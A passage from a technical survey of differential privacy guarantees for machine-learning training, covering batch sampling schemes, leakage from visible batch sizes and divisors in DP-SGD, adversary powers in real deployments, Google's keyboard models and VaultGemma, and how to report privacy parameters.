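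The substitution is not valid for more modern accountants, which use the full distribution of the privacy loss, because an adversary can establish a record's absence better under random allocation than under Poisson subsampling. Under Poisson subsampling with T = 100 and q = 0.01, a record in the dataset is never drawn during the epoch about 37 percent of the time. Even if no step shows any sign of the record, the output therefore cannot favour absence by a factor of more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7. Under random allocation, a record in the dataset must be used in some step, so unusually low numbers at every step are stronger evidence that it was absent.

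For a single epoch this rarely changes the reported ε, because detecting presence is the easier task and so determines ε. Che and Xu prove that, for detecting presence, random allocation is the more private scheme at every ε above some crossover point. But composition over several epochs uses the entire privacy curve, including the part where random allocation is worse. A trainer should therefore use an accountant made for random allocation, or a Poisson accountant with a slightly higher sampling rate, which another proof justifies.

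A formula can be more helpful than an accountant when someone is still choosing the settings. van Dijk and Ertan derived one for a single epoch of random allocation. It bounds how far the two error rates of the best attack can fall below the total of 1 that guessing gives. For long epochs the true shortfall is close to

√((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(T − 1)) / √(2π).

In the example with T = 100 and σ = 1, this is about 0.05, so an adversary guessing whether the record was present is right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if it knows the order.

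The proven bound is weaker. At σ = 1, the theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is about 20 times the actual shortfall, which makes the theorem useless for 100 steps. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes an epoch of 1.14 million steps, with 11.4 million records in batches of ten. The theorem also requires σ to be at least √(3/ln T), or about 0.46 for an epoch of this length. Over several epochs, the explicit bound grows in proportion to the number of epochs. The paper shows that the shortfall actually grows only with the square root of that number, but it does not yet give explicit constants.

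### When the batch sizes are visible

The guarantees for Poisson subsampling and random allocation assume that nobody sees how many records each batch contains. This assumption is reasonable when one trusted party trains the model. In federated learning, where many phones or hospitals send their own gradients, the server can count the messages and so learn the batch size. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) shows how to repair the guarantee.

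The problem arises because the proofs let the adversary know which batches all the other records joined. This assumption is harmless as long as only the noisy sums are visible. If the batch sizes are visible too, the adversary can subtract the number of other records from the size of each batch and see where the tested record was. A real adversary does not know the other records' batches, so the true leakage is smaller, but the usual proof no longer bounds it. Adding noise to the published batch sizes and accounting for them separately doesn't solve the problem. The batch sizes and the gradient sums depend on the same secret assignment, so releasing both may not be private even if each release is private on its own.

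Feldman and colleagues add a random number of dummy records with zero gradients to every batch. The server sees the total but can't tell whether one more message is a real record or a dummy. The analysis treats each step as releasing a count and a noisy sum, which existing accountants can handle together. In their experiments, ε rose by less than 1 percent once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 32 for Poisson batches of about 1,000 records.

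Dummies also help when batches have a maximum size. Normally, removing a record from an overfull batch makes room for another, so the sum loses one gradient and gains a different one. The sum can then move by 2C instead of C, which doubles the noise the step needs. With dummies, the accounting can treat the removed record as replaced by a dummy, so the sum moves by at most C. This is the only privacy analysis so far for random allocation with a maximum batch size.

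### Dividing by the size of the dataset or the batch

After adding noise, DP-SGD divides the sum by the expected batch size. Privacy proofs usually ignore this step. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that ignoring it is a mistake and that many published guarantees are therefore too strong.

The expected batch size is Nq, where N is the number of records. If the neighbouring dataset has one more record, the trainer divides the noisy gradient sum by (N + 1)q instead, which multiplies the noise's standard deviation by N/(N + 1). An adversary can detect this change by measuring how noisy the update is, without finding any trace of the record's gradient.

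The measurement is more precise for larger models, because each of the n parameters has its own noise. From n noisy numbers, the adversary can estimate the standard deviation with a relative error of about 1/√(2n), and the difference to detect is about 1/N. When N is large, one step therefore has roughly

μ ≈ √(2n)/N

from this source alone, assuming that the adversary can subtract the gradients. The ordinary bound does not depend on n, so for a large enough model the extra leakage must exceed it. The sampling rate does not help, because the divisor changes even if the record misses the batch.

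Some programs divide by the number of records in the batch. The divisor then changes only when the record takes part, but by a larger fraction, about one over the batch size. With a million parameters, the adversary can estimate the noise's scale to within 0.07 percent, while one more record in a batch of 256 changes that scale by 0.4 percent. The adversary can therefore infer the batch size, which the amplification proofs assume to be secret.

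Wang and colleagues prove that the usual guarantee can fail under both rules when q = 1. For smaller q, their theorems compare one bound with another and establish only that a violation is possible. (For division by Nq it is easy to see that the violation is real: if all the gradients are zero, the noise is the only thing in the update, and its size still depends on N.)

The researchers also audited single training steps of four published methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. All four leaked more than the usual bound allows. But the audits compared a dataset of four records with one of five, for which the noise differs by 20 percent. The networks had more than 20,000 parameters, so an adversary could easily detect the difference. Three of the audits also used a different version of Opacus from the methods' released code, because the researchers wanted the update rule that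 the papers describe. The audits confirm that the effect exists but don't show how large it is in ordinary training.

For the full 60,000 images of MNIST, Wang and colleagues again report noticeably weaker guarantees when the trainer divides by Nq. The approximation above suggests that the effect of any one step is small, with μ ≈ 0.004 for a network with 26,010 parameters and 0.029 for one with about 1.5 million. But over 10,000 steps, these values grow to 0.38 and 2.9 for an adversary who sees every update. The second value would leave very little privacy, so the objection matters for large models with long training runs.

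Their review of Opacus found that version 0.13.0 divided by the actual batch size and later versions by Nq. Recent versions round Nq down to a whole number, although the paper is inconsistent about when this began. Rounding makes no difference for most dataset sizes. But if one more record takes Nq from just below 256 to 256, the divisor jumps from 255 to 256, a far larger change than 1/N. Cebere and colleagues had earlier reported a related problem in Opacus on small datasets, where an audit found an ε of about 2.5 but the library's accountant gave 1.2.

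The standard reply is that dividing by a fixed public constant is post-processing and reveals nothing new, because anyone could multiply the update by that constant to recover the noisy sum. Van Dijk and Ertan make this point in a footnote about their own divisor. The reply is correct if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets. The divisor is the same when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record with another or with a blank, because N doesn't change. It is also the same when the trainer sets it in advance, to 256 for example, without looking at the size of the dataset.

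The assumption that the divisor is fixed and public fails if the code computes the divisor from the number of records while the trainer claims a guarantee for adding or removing one record. It also fails if the code divides by the actual batch size under Poisson subsampling or random allocation, since that size is neither fixed nor public. Under shuffling every batch has the same size, so the problem does not arise. Fixing the divisor before seeing the data solves the problem. A divisor that is slightly off only changes the effective learning rate, which the trainer has to choose anyway.

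## Which powers adversaries have in actual deployments

A real adversary's powers depend mostly on where training takes place and what the trainer releases. The table covers five common arrangements. Federated learning has two rows because participants and the server have different powers.

| Deployment | Adversary | Sees | Can insert | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | A customer | Answers to chosen queries, sometimes with probabilities | Records, if the trainer collects data from the public | Perhaps some of the training records |
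| Released weights | Anyone | The final model | Records, as above | Also the starting parameters, if the trainer fine-tuned a public model |
| Released checkpoints | Anyone | Several intermediate models | Records, perhaps designed after seeing earlier checkpoints | As for released weights |
| An outside provider's machines | The provider | The data, the gradients before noise and every model | Anything, if it tampers with the run | Every record and every batch |
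| Federated learning | A participant | The model in each round it joins | Any update | Its own data |
| Federated learning | The server | Each participant's update, or only their sum | An altered model to send out | Who took part in each round |

The outsiders in the first two rows can at most insert records into the training data, and they see only the final model or its answers. For ordinary neural networks, however, the proved ε is no smaller for them than for the standard adversary.

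A few published checkpoints can reveal nearly as much as all of them. In the earlier example of a single parameter that shrinks by a tenth at each of 100 steps, ε was about 1.7 when the adversary saw only the final model and 4.38 when it saw every update. Releasing every tenth model raises ε to about 4.2, because the adversary sees each step's influence before much of it has faded.

A provider with full access to its own machines is stronger than the standard adversary because it can read the records, while the standard adversary sees each update only after the trainer has added noise. In a blog post on threat models, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that differential privacy protects only a program's output, not the data on a server that someone hacks. A trainer who rents machines therefore has to rely on contracts or on security technology such as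 a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

### What participants in federated learning can do

In standard federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters, and the server combines these changes into the next model. Unlike most outsiders, participants can see the model during training and can send back any vector, even one that no real data could produce.

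*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained models for its Android keyboard. Each phone clips its own update, so a tampered phone could send one longer than the clipping threshold. Xu and colleagues note that misbehaving phones do not weaken the guarantee for phones that follow the rules.

A participant is still weaker than the standard adversary in some respects. In the 13 next-word models that Xu and colleagues list, a phone took part in at most two to eight rounds, depending on the model, and its turns were at least 54 to 909 rounds apart. The difference between two models that one phone sees therefore combines updates from many rounds. To see every round, an attacker would need many phones, or tampered phones that ignore the timer meant to keep their turns apart. The attacker also cannot choose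 the gradient of a stranger's phone, and can influence it only by changing the model that the phone receives. To subtract the other participants' updates, the attacker would need to know or control nearly all of them, and each round has 6,500 or more participants.

An attacker with enough phones could overcome some of these limits, and an organisation that takes part in every round, as one of a few hospitals might, would not face the first limit. It is therefore realistic here to assume, as the standard analysis does, that the adversary can see the updates and use arbitrary gradients. A privacy bound that assumed the intermediate models were hidden would not cover attacks by participants.

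Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. The server cannot inspect one person's update, either to learn about that person or to check for tampering. Participants still receive the same models and can still send any update they choose. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, the server adds the noise after aggregation, so it sees the exact sum, and users must trust it to add the noise correctly. Secure aggregation therefore does not justify a smaller ε for the released model.

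### Google's keyboard models

Google's earlier federated systems had no meaningful formal privacy guarantee. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that they added too little noise to provide one without privacy amplification from random sampling. The systems could not sample phones at random because they can take part only when charging and on a suitable network, which limits the server's control over which phones are available. The developers instead relied on audits to check for memorisation.

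The 2023 models use DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD that adds noise to the running total of all updates so far. The noise in successive totals is correlated, which allows accurate training without secret random sampling. The privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how far apart its turns are.

Xu and colleagues report zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) guarantees for more than twenty models. The zCDP parameter ρ limits the Rényi divergence of every order α to ρα, and a Gaussian mechanism has ρ = μ²/2. Their strongest guarantee has ρ = 0.25, which gives ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and their weakest has ρ = 1.86, which gives ε = 13.69 at the same δ. Each guarantee protects all the data on one device and covers every intermediate model and the final one. The guarantees do not account for tuning the training settings or choosing which checkpoint to launch.

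*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that gives participants less power. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, and a program inside trusted execution environments does all the training. A participant can still upload a malicious record, but cannot send a gradient directly and does not receive the successive models. Outsiders can inspect the program in a public log, and only programs that the phone approved before uploading can get the encryption keys.

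For an English model, the new system achieved ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in production. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.1 and 7.5. Typing speed and how often users corrected suggestions did not change significantly. The privacy improvement came from spacing out each phone's contributions, which the program could do because it had all the uploads in advance, and not from assuming a weaker adversary. In one comparison at 5,000 rounds, the new system used a phone's data in at most 3 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart, while the old system allowed up to 8 rounds, as close as 561 rounds apart.

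The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so Daly and colleagues do not claim any privacy amplification from random sampling. They suggest that the program could hide this selection by shuffling the uploads, or by requesting more than it needs and secretly using only some. They acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses, so the new system replaces some trust in Google's servers with trust in the hardware.

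### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released with open weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They used the standard accounting, which assumes that the adversary sees the training updates, although outsiders receive only the final model.

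The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not one person or one document. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counted separately. If a document filled seven sequences, the general rule for groups would guarantee only ε = 14 for the whole document, with δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who wrote hundreds of the training documents would get no useful guarantee for all of them together. The keyboard models have a larger ε at a similar δ, but they may protect a person better because their guarantee covers everything on the phone.

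The trainers formed batches by truncated Poisson subsampling, so the privacy accounting matches the actual batches. Chua and colleagues had used this method, which pads and caps batches, for advertising records. The trainers also defined neighbouring datasets by replacing a sequence with a blank, which avoids the problem Wang and colleagues found with divisors that depend on the number of records.

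VaultGemma's ε of 2 holds against an adversary who sees the updates only if Google keeps secret which sequences were in each batch. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, which would fill about 13 billion sequences, so an average sequence entered about four batches. If that adversary knew which four, μ would be √4/0.614 ≈ 3.3, which corresponds to an ε of about 25 at the same δ.

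Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no continuations within an edit distance of 10 percent. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some memorisation in the same kind of test.

If the samples were independent, finding no match in a million would put the match rate below about 3 per million with 95 percent confidence. The formal guarantee does not depend on this test, which looked for near-copies of ordinary training text and included no canaries designed to be easy to memorise. An adversary can learn that a passage was in the training data even if the model cannot reproduce it. Some of the drop in memorisation may also come from VaultGemma having learned less in general, since it scored 11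 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 percent for the similar-sized, non-private Gemma 3.

### Defending a large ε with audits

Trainers who cannot reach a useful accuracy at ε = 2 often accept 8 or 10. One defence of these values is that the proof covers an adversary far more powerful than anyone likely to attack the model, while audits that give the adversary realistic powers find much less leakage. The earlier audits of final models support this argument, since their lower bounds were often below 2 when the proved ε was 8. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to generating synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend adding audits to the formal guarantee to get a clearer view of the practical risk. They consider an audit essential before anyone uses or shares the data.

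Modi and colleagues propose that algorithm designers try to lower the audited ε, but they acknowledge a wide body of work warning that such evaluations can mislead. They say the audited ε measures vulnerability to current attacks and can rise as researchers invent new ones. It rose sharply on CIFAR-10, for example, when auditors started from pre-trained parameters. A low audited ε is therefore weak evidence that a proved ε of 10 is safe.

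A better defence is to report the full trade-off function, which needs no audit. A single pair of ε and δ can make DP-SGD look far worse than it is, as in the earlier 100-step run. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image classification in which the pair alone would allow an adversary to detect 99.95 percent of records at a false positive rate of 10 percent. The full trade-off function gives a limit of 61 percent at the same false positive rate, even for the standard adversary.

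For a run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ that follows a Gaussian curve, μ is about 1.67. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detection rate is at most about 25 percent, whereas ε alone would allow 99.97 percent. That is still 25 times the rate from guessing, so the model is not strongly private, but the trainer can prove this limit without assuming anything about the adversary.

### What to report

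*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's final advice on judging privacy claims, published in March 2025. According to NIST's announcement, the changes from the earlier draft made the language more precise. Co-author Gary Howarth said in the announcement that there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness.

The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) described an ε of at most 1 as strong protection in most cases. It called the situation less clear for values between 1 and 20, which many deployments use. Experiments had shown that the larger values do not always give meaningful privacy, although they may in some settings. The draft also described the unit of privacy as more important in many ways than ε. In its example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin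 spice lattes a shop sells in a month. A guarantee that protects each sale separately would not hide that this customer bought a great many.

Near and Darais advised trainers to report both the original parameters and the converted ε, so that others can repeat the conversion with a different δ. In their example, the same zCDP guarantee with ρ = 0.1 gives ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. Gomez and colleagues add that a run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

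To avoid this problem, Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ. The trainer computes the trade-off function with a numerical accountant, then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never indicates more privacy than that function. They also measure how much the two curves differ. In the image example, shifting both error rates by 0.1 percentage points was enough to cover the difference, compared with 21.7 points for the usual pair of ε and δ.

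A Gaussian curve fits worse for a run like VaultGemma's, which has little noise and a tiny sampling rate. The curve needs μ ≈ 0.33 to allow for an ε of 2 at VaultGemma's δ, and an adversary could then detect about 17 percent of sequences at a false positive rate of 10 percent. The approximation for small sampling rates gives μ ≈ 0.05 for ordinary error rates, which lowers the detection rate to about 11 percent. The larger μ is necessary only because extremely rare updates reveal a lot. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing the fit before treating μ as a complete description, and in this case the trainer should publish the whole curve.

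A guarantee also depends on choices that no single number describes. The appendix by Xu and colleagues is a good model for reporting them. It states whom users must trust, which uses of the data the guarantee covers, which outputs it protects, what counts as one unit of privacy, how neighbouring datasets differ and how the accounting works. In *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry*, Altman, Ayalde Gibbons and colleagues (2025) propose a public database of deployments to encourage common standards. They were still revising the proposal in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

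### What an added assumption costs

A smaller ε that depends on an extra assumption can be useful, but the trainer should report it next to the standard ε and name the assumption, because it adds another way for the guarantee to fail. Even the standard guarantee needs some secrecy. Near and Darais warn in their draft that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies it.

A privacy bound that assumes the intermediate models stay hidden stops applying if they leak. In Bok and colleagues' logistic regression on MNIST, ε after 100 epochs was 5.60 for an adversary who saw only the final model. If someone stole the intermediate models, the best remaining guarantee in that comparison would be an ε of 49.88. The keyboard models' ε would stay the same after such a leak because it already covers every intermediate model.

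Further training on the same data can also undo much of the benefit. Suppose a hospital trains the shrinking one-parameter model for 100 steps each year, releases it, and resumes training from the released version the next year. After ten years and 1,000 steps, ε would still be about 1.7 if all the earlier models had stayed secret. But each yearly release is an intermediate model of the longer run. Against an adversary who compares all ten, μ = √10 × 0.44 ≈ 1.4, which gives an ε of about 6.4. The hospital would have to account for the combined privacy loss of all the releases, even though each one met the bound on its own.

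The trainer must also enforce the assumption, even when something goes wrong. Daly and colleagues describe a program that releases a checkpoint every 10 rounds and crashes during round 206. If the operator could restart it from round 190, the program would release round 200 again with fresh noise, and comparing the two versions would reveal more than the privacy accounting allows. Their key management service therefore lets the program resume only from the saved states of rounds 200 to 205. A trainer who relied on hidden checkpoints would need controls at least as strict, covering every backup, every log and every employee with access to the models.
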